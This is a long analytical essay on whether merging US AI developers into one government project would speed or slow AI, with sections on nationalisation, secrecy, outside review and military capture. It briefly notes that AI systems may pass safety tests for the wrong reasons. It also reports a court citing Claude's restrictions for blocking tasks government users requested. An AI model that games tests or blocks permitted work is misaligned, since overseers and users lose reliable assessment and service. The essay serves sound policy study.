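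### Why a shareholding is not a monopoly

A government that owns shares in several AI companies leaves them all free to train new models, and may even have a reason to want them to go faster. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

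The government already shares in AI companies' profits through taxes. Federal corporation tax takes $21 of every $100 of profit, and a 5% stake would add only about $4 from the remaining $79. The bigger effect of the shares may be political. OpenAI has suggested putting them into accounts that belong to American households, and a president who delayed a model would then be reducing the value of voters' savings.

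In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. If investors lost confidence, a government that owned half the shares might pay to continue research that the market would have stopped.

State ownership can also slow change. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar rights over an AI developer might protect jobs that a new model threatened.

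The government would come closest to a monopoly by holding large stakes in every major developer. Suppose a new model costs one company 20 to develop and earns it 40, of which 30 comes from customers who leave a rival. The company gains 20 by developing it. An owner with half of both companies would gain 20 from the model's earnings, lose 15 from the rival's lost sales and bear 10 of the cost, for a net loss of 5. That owner would prefer that nobody developed the model. This is the replacement effect again, across two companies. It would matter only if the government used its votes to pursue profit and no outsider could take the same customers.

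### Calls for full nationalisation

Some writers want the government to take over the companies completely. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose this if investors give up on the two leading developers. They would turn the companies' research into something like the national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities.

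Their plan would probably slow the two companies. It would limit training resources according to public cost and benefit, drop the goal of artificial general intelligence, bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service, and let unhappy staff leave. But it would not create a single project. Google, Meta and others could still hire those people and train whatever they liked, so much of the work might move to those companies.

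The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go further. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. This 1950 law lets a president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in 2025.

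The Act is a poor tool for confiscation. Its original text let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court also ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, and the Constitution requires fair payment for property that the government takes. Ackerman's plan would therefore need at least a new law. The Act's existing powers are suited to increasing supply quickly, but they could slow commercial AI as a side effect if government orders took chips that companies would otherwise have used for new models.

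### Wentworth and Davidson

Wentworth thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important consideration, delay. When another reader raised the American nuclear programme, Wentworth replied that the Manhattan Project was not a test of centralisation, because the comparison there was between "doing-the-thing-at-all" and not doing it.

Wentworth slightly understates the work that came before the Manhattan Project. A British government committee had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and American universities already had small government contracts. But no private industry was racing to build one, so his distinction between the bomb and fusion holds. To predict how a monopoly will affect a technology, one first has to ask who would fund it otherwise. In 2026, private investors are funding AI on an enormous scale, which makes it more like fusion in the 1960s as Wentworth describes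 it.

Fusion is an imperfect guide, since budget cuts and weak magnets also held it back. Wentworth's account also suggests why AI might turn out differently. The tokamak's supporters won because they could predict how performance would improve with size. AI developers have similar rules for how performance improves with compute, and many of their advances have come from building bigger models with methods they already had. If most of the remaining progress will come from scale, one large project may be the fastest way to get it, just as France built reactors quickly by repeating a design that already worked. If further progress needs a different approach, a single project is more likely to miss it. This is probably the main disagreement between people who expect a merger to slow AI and people who expect the opposite.

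Davidson and Hadshar had listed bureaucracy only as a reason why a merger might not increase the American lead over China. Davidson did not favour slowing AI through bureaucracy, because a bureaucratic project would also be worse at prioritising safety work, but he called Wentworth's position reasonable.

### Reasons to expect more speed, or less

Forethought's published analysis leaves open whether a single government project would speed up or slow down AI. Pooling the companies' compute would speed up the work, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it. China might also try to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

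A project that sped up AI at first could still slow it at the most dangerous stage. If pooling the companies' resources gave the United States a longer lead, its government could pause once AI reached roughly human level without falling behind. However, a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find a pause harder to defend. The most prominent official proposal for a single project had that aim. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first.

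One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post thought that management would matter more than compute, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to abandon a training run. A single project has one set of managers, while a competitive industry is led by whichever company has the best managers.

To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose that an average company makes its methods 2.5 times as efficient each year, and that companies vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of five such companies would on average achieve about 3.1 times, while a merged project of average quality would achieve only 2.5 times, even if merging added no bureaucracy. The gap would be smaller in practice, because companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff.

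Another reader thought a single project would be faster because it would have more money. Competition pushes the price of AI services down towards the cost of running them, but a project with no rival could charge much more. It could also pay researchers less, because they would have nowhere else to go in the United States. One of the authors replied that a project with a big lead could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for its own research. Like AT&T, it would then deploy technology slowly and expensively but work fast in the laboratory. Slow deployment would do little to reduce any danger from the most advanced models themselves.

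Most thinkers outside the AI safety community expect nationalisation to slow AI, and object to it for that reason. In the R Street Institute's article, Adam Thierer argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical solutions to support, and that bureaucracies are better at preserving what exists than at finding something new. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interest of the existing companies. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, expects nationalised laboratories to produce safer but slower and less capable AI.

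Thierer and Wentworth therefore agree about the likely effect but not about whether it is desirable. Neither Thierer nor Khanna estimates how large the effect would be. Thierer's evidence comes mainly from regulated private industries such as airlines and broadcasting, where the government limited entry and controlled prices, so it bears more directly on the services people can buy than on what a well-funded state laboratory could invent.

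### How long would pooled compute help?

A simple calculation helps compare the gain from pooling with the loss from slower invention. Researchers often measure progress by effective compute, the computing power behind a model multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the methods become twice as efficient, the same chips do the work of twice as many.

Suppose that five equal companies each make their methods three times as efficient every year. A merged project starts with five times the compute of any one company, but because of bureaucracy and the loss of variety, its methods become only twice as efficient each year. If the number of chips grows at the same rate either way, the merged project's advantage over any one company after t years is 5 × (2/3)ᵗ. This is 3.3 after one year, 2.2 after two and 1.5 after three, and it reaches 1 after 3.97 years, when the companies catch up.

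In general, the advantage lasts for ln k / ln (a/b) years, where k is the one-off gain in compute, a is the yearly improvement in the methods of separate companies and b is the merged project's. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| One-off gain in compute | Separate companies' yearly improvement | Merged project's yearly improvement | Years until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 2 times | 4.0 |
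| 5 times | 3 times | 2.5 times | 8.8 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 2 times | 2.3 |
| 20 times | 3 times | 2 times | 7.4 |

If the largest company already had 40% of the compute, a single project with all of it would have 2.5 times as much as that company. Even that may overstate the gain, because much of the companies' compute serves customers, and their chips sit in separate data centres, which makes it difficult to use them all for one model.

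The 20-fold gain needs new money as well as a merger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that a national project with spending on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That was roughly two years ahead of the trend at the time. Epoch has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, which is a factor of about 20 over two years. A project that began now would gain less, because private companies have kept expanding since.

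If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. At that pace, the gain from pooling five companies' compute would equal only about seven months of ordinary progress.

The long-run loss is also modest if only the methods suffer. With compute still growing 4.5 times a year and methods improving twofold, effective compute grows ninefold a year, about 84% of the old speed on a logarithmic scale. After five years the merged project would be about two months behind where the separate companies would have been.

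To slow AI as much as Wentworth expects, a single project would probably have to buy chips more slowly too. If yearly budgets limited compute to doubling each year, effective compute would grow fourfold a year, and the project would progress about half as fast as the separate companies had. The advantage from pooling would be gone after 16 months. After five years, the merged project would be where the separate companies would have been after about three years and three months. So the budget matters at least as much as the bureaucracy, and a government that wanted to win a race with China would be unlikely to limit spending.

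This calculation treats effective compute as a good measure of capability, which is doubtful when a new idea makes possible something the old methods could not have achieved with any amount of compute. If such ideas matter a lot and come mostly from small teams, the calculation understates how much merging would slow AI.

### What is different about AI

Private money is the most obvious difference between AI and earlier state programmes such as fusion. AI investors have been willing to fund very large losses. Fortune reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026. That is about 7% of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on all research and development. A state project would have to replace this money, either by earning it from customers or by competing for it in every year's budget.

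But this difference could disappear if private investment collapsed. Schneier and Sanders wrote when AI share prices were falling, and they proposed nationalisation only if private investors abandoned the companies. The alternative to a state project would then be a much smaller private industry. By Wentworth's reasoning about the Manhattan Project, nationalisation would speed up AI in that situation, even if it could slow AI during a boom.

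A government project would probably also require security clearances, as the NSA has proposed for cryptography, and some foreign researchers could not get them. The Manhattan Project did employ foreign scientists, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor. But it recruited refugees during a war, when few of them had anywhere better to go. An AI researcher who loses access in the United States could join a company abroad, which would slow the government project and speed up a foreign competitor.

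Most earlier monopolies could also control the supply of the product. The British Post Office could refuse to license a telephone company, but nobody can withdraw an AI model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. Khanna argues that the comparison with nuclear power fails because a government can guard a reactor but not software already on millions of laptops. He thinks the comparison works better for the few most capable models. A single project could therefore delay the next generation of American models much more easily than it could withdraw published ones, which anyone with enough computers could go on improving.

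A merged project might not be slower than separate companies if AI systems do much of the research. The calculation so far has treated pooling as a one-off gain, on the assumption that a larger project has no better ideas than a small one. But a project with five times the compute could run five times as many AI researchers. Separate companies that improve efficiency threefold a year double it about 1.58 times a year, while a merged project that improves it twofold doubles it once. The merged project would therefore need to work about 58% faster to keep up. If the extra AI researchers speed up its work by more than that, it never falls behind.

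Putting more researchers in one project might not speed AI up much. Five times as many researchers rarely produce five times as many results, because they try the same things and wait for the same experiments. A shortage of compute for experiments could also limit progress, though a merged project would have more compute too. Automated research makes a merger more likely to speed AI up. It also weakens the argument that separate labs try a wider variety of approaches, since a single project could have its AI systems pursue many approaches at once if its managers were willing to allow it.

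### Fewer attempts instead of slower ones

A merger might also reduce the danger without slowing AI. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post compared each advanced AI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls represent disastrous systems. If each project has an independent 5% chance of disaster, five projects have a 23% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 5% for a single project working at the same speed.

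Davidson replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. One careful company could publish a method that works, or strong evidence that the usual training is dangerous, and its rivals would then have to respond. He expected this benefit to outweigh the risk for the next few years, but thought the balance could easily reverse once AI became capable of designing weapons that could end the world. He later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

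The urn argument is weaker if the projects share methods, because their failures are not independent. If five companies train their models in much the same way, the models may all be safe or all be dangerous, so merging the companies would change the odds of a dangerous model very little. The number of attempts also depends on what a single project does after its first success. If it trains five models in a row with nobody outside to object, it draws from the urn as often as five companies that train one model each.

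### China

An American monopoly would not bind Chinese developers. Schneier and Sanders put the best Chinese and openly available models only a few months behind the leading American ones. This limits how much a slow American project could hold back AI worldwide.

Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by six months, and China's keep up their present pace. A merged American project would first gain about seven months by pooling compute, extending the lead to about thirteen. If it then progressed at half the old speed, because of tight budgets and slower invention, Chinese developers would catch up in a little over two years. After that, American delay would no longer slow the world's most advanced AI. If the project could not pool its compute effectively, Chinese developers would catch up in about a year.

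A slower or more closed American project might also slow Chinese companies, which learn from published American research and from using American models. On the other hand, Forethought's analysis points out that an American merger might persuade the Chinese government that AI was worth a national effort of its own. One author thought China would be persuaded simply by the United States putting all its resources into one project, whatever that project achieved. China might also merge its companies faster and more efficiently, in which case a policy meant to slow AI would have created a second state project with strong reasons to hurry.

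## What does secrecy do to a monopoly's work?

A single American AI project would probably do most of its work in secret, since its supporters mainly want to stay ahead of China. Secrecy can slow a technology even when the monopoly is well funded and well run, because it stops outsiders from building on the monopoly's discoveries and leaves fewer people to notice its mistakes. The American nuclear programme is the best case for studying both effects, because Congress wrote unusually strict secrecy into the law that created it.

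### Secret from the start

Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for nuclear information. Anything about making or using atomic weapons, producing their explosive material or getting power from that material became "restricted data", which stayed secret until the Atomic Energy Commission cleared it for release. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress was continuing the rigid controls of the wartime Manhattan Project.

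The rule also covered private citizens, so a physicist who had never worked for the government could create restricted data by working out a bomb design at home. When it revised the Act, the U.S. Congress (1954) described the free exchange of ideas and criticism as essential to scientific progress, and it told the Commission to keep releasing whatever it safely could. But officials had little reason to hurry, because releasing something dangerous might end their careers, while hardly anyone would complain if they kept a harmless paper secret.

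### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said that he had used only publicly available information. The government sued to stop publication. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that under its theory the government had to show only that the article fit the definition of restricted data and that the publisher had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country, not that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

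Judge Robert Warren banned publication that March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes advanced industry and many scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country work faster by steering it past "blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an essential step out of their equation for a chain reaction, which nobody noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would be serious, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

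The ban lasted about six months. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979. The restricted data law delayed one determined outsider but could not stop several at once. No higher court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret, and the law is still in force.

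### Secrets that protected the Commission

In the 1940s, doctors working for the bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to study how the body absorbs and excretes it. President Bill Clinton later appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate such work. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of its 1995 report, recounts that in December 1946 a former medical officer of the project recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the project the following month, and one of its officials refused to release the report, warning that it could bring "a devastating lawsuit".

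That April a Commission memo extended this reasoning to every report on human experiments. Colonel O. G. Haywood told staff not to release any document that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to The Harvard Crimson. Public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. In 1948 an insurance official considered whether one report might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. Meanwhile, the Commission publicly claimed that it limited scientific secrecy to matters of national security.

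ACHRE accepts that some officials may have sincerely believed that bad publicity would endanger national security. Secrecy still harmed the science. The full report on the plutonium injections, written in 1950, supplied the evidence for widely used safety procedures for plutonium workers. The public could not get it until 1971, so outside scientists could not check that evidence. The Commission did relax its secrecy, and by 1955 it classified less than 5% of its medical programme.

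### Oppenheimer's clearance

Secrecy also gives an institution a way to exclude its critics. After the war, Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Harry Truman ordered one anyway. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, his permission to see secret information. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, his past links with Communists and a false story he had told security officers in 1943.

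A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. His lawyers had no clearance and could not see some of the evidence, while the FBI listened to his telephone calls. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four to one in late June, a day before the clearance would have expired.

The Commission's majority said it was judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his advice. That is hard to accept in full, because his advice was among the original charges and the board's majority had called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites a "flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations"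 and later evidence of bias.

Losing a clearance harms an expert in a monopoly more than losing a job harms one in a competitive industry. An engineer fired by one company can join another and stay informed. After Oppenheimer lost his clearance, he could still speak in public, but he could no longer learn the facts he needed to give useful advice on nuclear weapons.

### What secrecy orders did to invention

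The best measurement of secrecy's effect on invention comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office had the same kind of power it later used against Davida's encryption device. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) counts about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In some fields, including radar and synthetic rubber, more than half of the applications became secret at the height of the war. Inventors who received an order could not publish or sell the invention, and had no right of appeal. The government cancelled nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so their effects are unusually easy to study.

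Gross first compared firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms that had a larger share of their wartime applications made secret by the government were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research agency. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts this because large firms, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, reacted less.

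He then looked at whether later inventors built on the secret inventions. The government chose important inventions to keep secret, and these later received more than one and a half times as many citations as similar patents, so a direct comparison with ordinary patents would mislead. Gross instead used filing dates, because the government could keep an application from July 1940 secret for more than five years but one from spring 1945 for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with non-secret ones from the same year and technical class.

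For firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, and they received about 65% more citations in total. Most of the difference came from inventions three or four years after the original. The difference then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

Sales suffered as well. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the gap had closed.

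The orders also did what the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped. As with the NSA's requests to AI companies, keeping American work from an enemy meant accepting some delay to that work.

Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations for firms with government research contracts, possibly because these firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with others, especially military suppliers. The staff of a single AI project would resemble these contractors. Secrecy might therefore mainly slow outsiders, and slow the project only a little as long as its teams could talk to one another.

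The Manhattan Project often did not let its teams talk to each other. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians at Los Alamos, who did long calculations without knowing their purpose, finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them they were working on a bomb, they finished nine in three months. Their pace rose ninefold, though the figures rest on Feynman's memory, and the group was also becoming more experienced.

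### Should anyone train advanced AI in secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that training artificial general intelligence in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He expected the developer to hide the system for months while using it to speed up further research. A few dozen people would have to determine whether it was trustworthy, and an equally small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Such a group could also gain great power before outsiders knew enough to object.

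More experts are more likely to catch a subtle flaw, since any one person will probably miss it. Suppose each expert who studies a system has a 1% chance of noticing a certain problem. Ten experts together have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 200 have about 87%. Real experts share assumptions, so the gain would be smaller, but a small team chosen by one employer probably shares more of them. The French physicists' mistake went uncorrected for a year even though scientists in several countries were working on the same problem.

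Outside checking probably matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. A bomb either explodes or doesn't, and physicists largely agreed on how to calculate whether it would. Researchers have no agreed test of whether an advanced AI system is safe, and a system may behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. The lack of an agreed test also makes it hard to judge secret decisions, such as officials' reported rejection of unreleased models in 2026.

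One argument for secrecy is that it guards against theft. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without paying for the training, and the developer cannot take it back. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by RAND, the research institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. Theft would be especially damaging to a monopoly meant to slow AI, because the thief could develop the monopoly's results further without the same restraint. Secrecy about methods can also keep rivals in the blind alleys that Judge Warren described.

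Kokotajlo himself had once worried that openness would intensify a race that the least careful developer might win, but he came to expect an intense race whether or not developers were open. Secrecy may also fail to keep information from the rivals it is meant to exclude. Vice President Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb until he became president in April 1945, and by then Soviet spies had already sent information about its design to Moscow.

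The two sides are partly arguing about different secrets. Suppose a project leads its nearest rival by twelve months, and theft of its weights would wipe out the lead. A 30% chance of theft then shortens its expected lead by 3.6 months. If publishing its safety tests and a description of what its models can do would shorten the lead by one month, the weights are much more worth protecting than the test results. Kokotajlo's objection applies mostly to hiding the results, and the theft argument applies mostly to the weights. It is harder to decide whether to keep training methods secret, because outsiders may need to know them to judge whether a system is safe, and rivals would benefit most from the same details.

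### Outside review of a secret project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project, but proposes ways to make one safer. Several would work even if most of the project stayed secret. The most important is a board of civilian technical experts with access to the project's data centres, staff and records. Congress would give the board the legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally.

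One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy must give the board access to the plants and respond to its recommendations, but may reject those recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be binding, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's are for power stations.

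The project would also have an inspector general, who could demand records and hear complaints from staff. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public must receive those reports within 60 days, minus any parts that could threaten national security. A team that develops ways to check compliance with international agreements could work outside the project, with lighter clearances and foreign partners, because it would not need access to the most powerful models.

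Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving staff who disagree with their managers a procedure like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three, preferably from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. The objector can stay anonymous by having a representative present the case, and can appeal. This procedure would have protected someone in Oppenheimer's position only if managers could not retaliate by revoking their clearance. Government rules now forbid agencies to revoke clearances as punishment for whistleblowing, but an employee may struggle to prove that motive because the Supreme Court sharply limited outside review of clearance decisions in 1988.

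Finding reviewers would be difficult because most people who understand advanced AI well work for the companies that the project would absorb. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent safety organisations instead. Those reviewers would also need clearances, and if the project's managers controlled who got one, the managers could choose who reviewed their work.

The rules on what may stay secret matter as much as the reviewers do. An inspector general with full access in 1947 would have found Haywood's memo, but officials could still have cut it from the public report. In 1951 Truman ordered officials to classify information only for national security, and later presidents expressly banned the use of classification to hide embarrassing information. But Truman's order did not override secrecy based on a statute. If Congress created a version of restricted data for AI, it would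 have to write the ban on hiding embarrassments into the law itself.

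## Does the military end up steering the monopoly?

Military capture happens when defence or intelligence agencies come to set a civilian programme's goals, budget or rules. How secret a state project is and what it works on depend largely on who sponsors it. A project that costs billions a year needs a powerful defender whenever the legislature votes on budgets. Defence departments are natural sponsors because they usually have the most money and the best case for urgency, and they expect the project to serve their needs in return.

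Military capture is a particular problem if the monopoly is meant to slow a dangerous technology, because military use can speed up while civilian use slows down. Suppose a country's AI companies have 100 units of compute and use 2 of them for military work. The government merges the companies into one project with 60 units, and the project's military sponsor takes half. Total compute has fallen by 40%, but military work now gets 30 units, fifteen times as much as before.

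### A civilian commission that made bombs

Congress meant the Atomic Energy Commission to be civilian. Many scientists had protested an earlier bill that would have given the armed forces more control, and the 1946 Act put five civilian commissioners in charge. But the Act made the common defence the "paramount objective" of atomic policy and required a military officer to head the division that developed weapons. It also created a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could take objections to the president. The president had to approve weapons production at least once a year, and relied on the armed forces to say how many bombs they needed.

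In April 1947 the Commission probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them completely assembled. According to declassified official figures, which are slightly higher for that period, the American stockpile grew from 9 warheads in 1946 to 299 in 1950, 18,638 in 1960 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967, doubling about every 21 months on average. President Truman approved three large expansions of production between 1949 and 1952, and well over half of the Commission's spending in the 1950s went on weapons and the material for them. By the end of 1960, the country had only a handful of civilian nuclear power stations.

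The Commission's monopoly did not cause the arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began a year later, so an army department would have built thousands of warheads too. But before 1954 nobody else could build a power reactor, so civilian projects had to wait behind weapons for the same uranium and engineers.

Military work also sped up some civilian technology. The navy's reactor group directed the design of the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, and adapted it from a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. Britain's Calder Hall supplied electricity to the public, but its main purpose was to make plutonium for bombs. Civilian users benefited when they could use something the military already wanted, but had to wait for anything else.

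### The Space Shuttle's wings

The Air Force influenced the Shuttle without owning it. In the 1960s it had tried twice to send its own astronauts into orbit. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the first project, a small winged spacecraft, in 1963. The second was a crewed laboratory for photographing the Soviet Union, and its expected cost doubled to $3 billion before President Richard Nixon cancelled it in 1969. Heppenheimer explains in *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999) that the Air Force could then put its own crews in orbit only by working with NASA. NASA needed the Air Force too, because military satellites were a large part of the traffic that was supposed to make the Shuttle pay for itself.

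The Air Force wanted the Shuttle to have a cargo bay 60 feet long and 15 feet wide that could hold 50,000 to 65,000 pounds, according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*. NASA had first proposed a smaller one. The Air Force also wanted the Shuttle to have cross-range, the ability to glide far to either side of its path on the way down.

Recent wars explain much of the interest in cross-range. In August 1968 an American satellite photographed Soviet troops gathering to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film reached Washington after the invasion. The Air Force wanted a Shuttle that could take off from California, circle the Earth once over the poles and land where it started. The Earth turns about 22.5 degrees during an orbit of about 90 minutes, which moves the California runway about 1,280 miles east. The Air Force therefore asked for a cross-range of 1,100 nautical miles, or about 1,265 miles.

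Maxime Faget, who devised the shape of the first American astronauts' capsule, had designed a Shuttle with short, straight wings that could glide at most 230 miles to the side. It would fall through the upper atmosphere belly first and fly like an aeroplane only just before landing. The cross-range requirement ruled this design out, so NASA chose delta wings, large triangles that give more lift at very high speeds. A delta wing with the same span is much bigger and heavier, and more of its surface needs protection from heat. Every extra kilogram on a vehicle that goes into orbit means a kilogram less of cargo. *What Shaped the Design* adds that the delta made the nose, the front edges of the wings and the underside hotter, which further complicated the heat protection.

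Safety was also a reason for the delta wing. Alfred Draper, an engineer at an Air Force laboratory, argued that Faget's Shuttle would be dangerous to fly because it would come down fully stalled and then dive 15,000 feet to pick up speed. Cross-range is also useful in an emergency, when a crew may need to reach a distant runway. NASA might therefore have chosen a delta wing even without the Air Force, though perhaps a smaller one.

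Tight budgets probably harmed the design more than the wings did. In May 1971 the White House budget office proposed to cap NASA's spending at $3.2 billion a year, and Heppenheimer writes that NASA responded by limiting the Shuttle to $1 billion a year. That was too little for a fully reusable vehicle, so NASA settled for a fuel tank it threw away on every flight and boosters it had to rebuild.

The Air Force spent billions of dollars on a Shuttle launch site in California and was preparing for a first flight there when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. It then moved most of its satellites to Titan rockets, closed the site before any Shuttle had launched from it, and flew its last dedicated Shuttle mission in 1992. NASA kept flying the Shuttle until 2011, but none of its 135 flights went over the poles or made the one-orbit trip that had justified the cross-range. Civilian missions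 carried the extra weight for thirty years to meet Air Force requirements, though the Air Force had paid almost nothing towards developing the Shuttle and made little use of its special abilities.

### Programmes that stayed civilian

NASA's Apollo Moon programme was instead sponsored by Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to beat the Soviet Union in public. At its peak in 1966, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. The Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had their own rockets and spy satellites, so they had little reason to interfere with Apollo. In 1967 Johnson said that space photography alone was worth ten times what the whole space programme had cost.

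NASA could also resist pressure while it was well funded. In 1966 the chairman of the Senate space committee urged it to use the Air Force's planned laboratory instead of its own space station, and a House subcommittee wanted a joint project with the Air Force in charge. NASA replied that the laboratory was too small, and that a larger version would cost another $480 million and take four years. The critics gave way. In January 1971, when NASA had much less money, it accepted the Air Force's terms for the Shuttle.

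France's state research body, the CEA, built the country's nuclear weapons as well as its early reactors, and some of those reactors made plutonium for bombs. But the electricity company EDF funded its power stations through customers' bills and loans. In 1969 it adopted an American reactor design that was poorly suited to making bomb material. By then the CEA had other reactors for that purpose.

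Civilian programmes are probably safest from military control when they have their own income or political backing and the military can get what it needs elsewhere. American AI companies met both conditions in 2026, because they had millions of private customers and the military had several companies to choose from. A single government project might not meet either condition.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

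The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By early 2026, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

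On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude suppliers for security reasons. According to an April order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

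Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had punished the company illegally by designating it a supply chain risk, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order still let the military stop buying Claude. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the order barred the government from telling every federal agency to cut ties with Anthropic, or telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company.

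On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled by two votes to one that the department could lawfully exclude Claude from its own systems. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for, and a disagreement between the two sides about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way. The majority thought that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not responded by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive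 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

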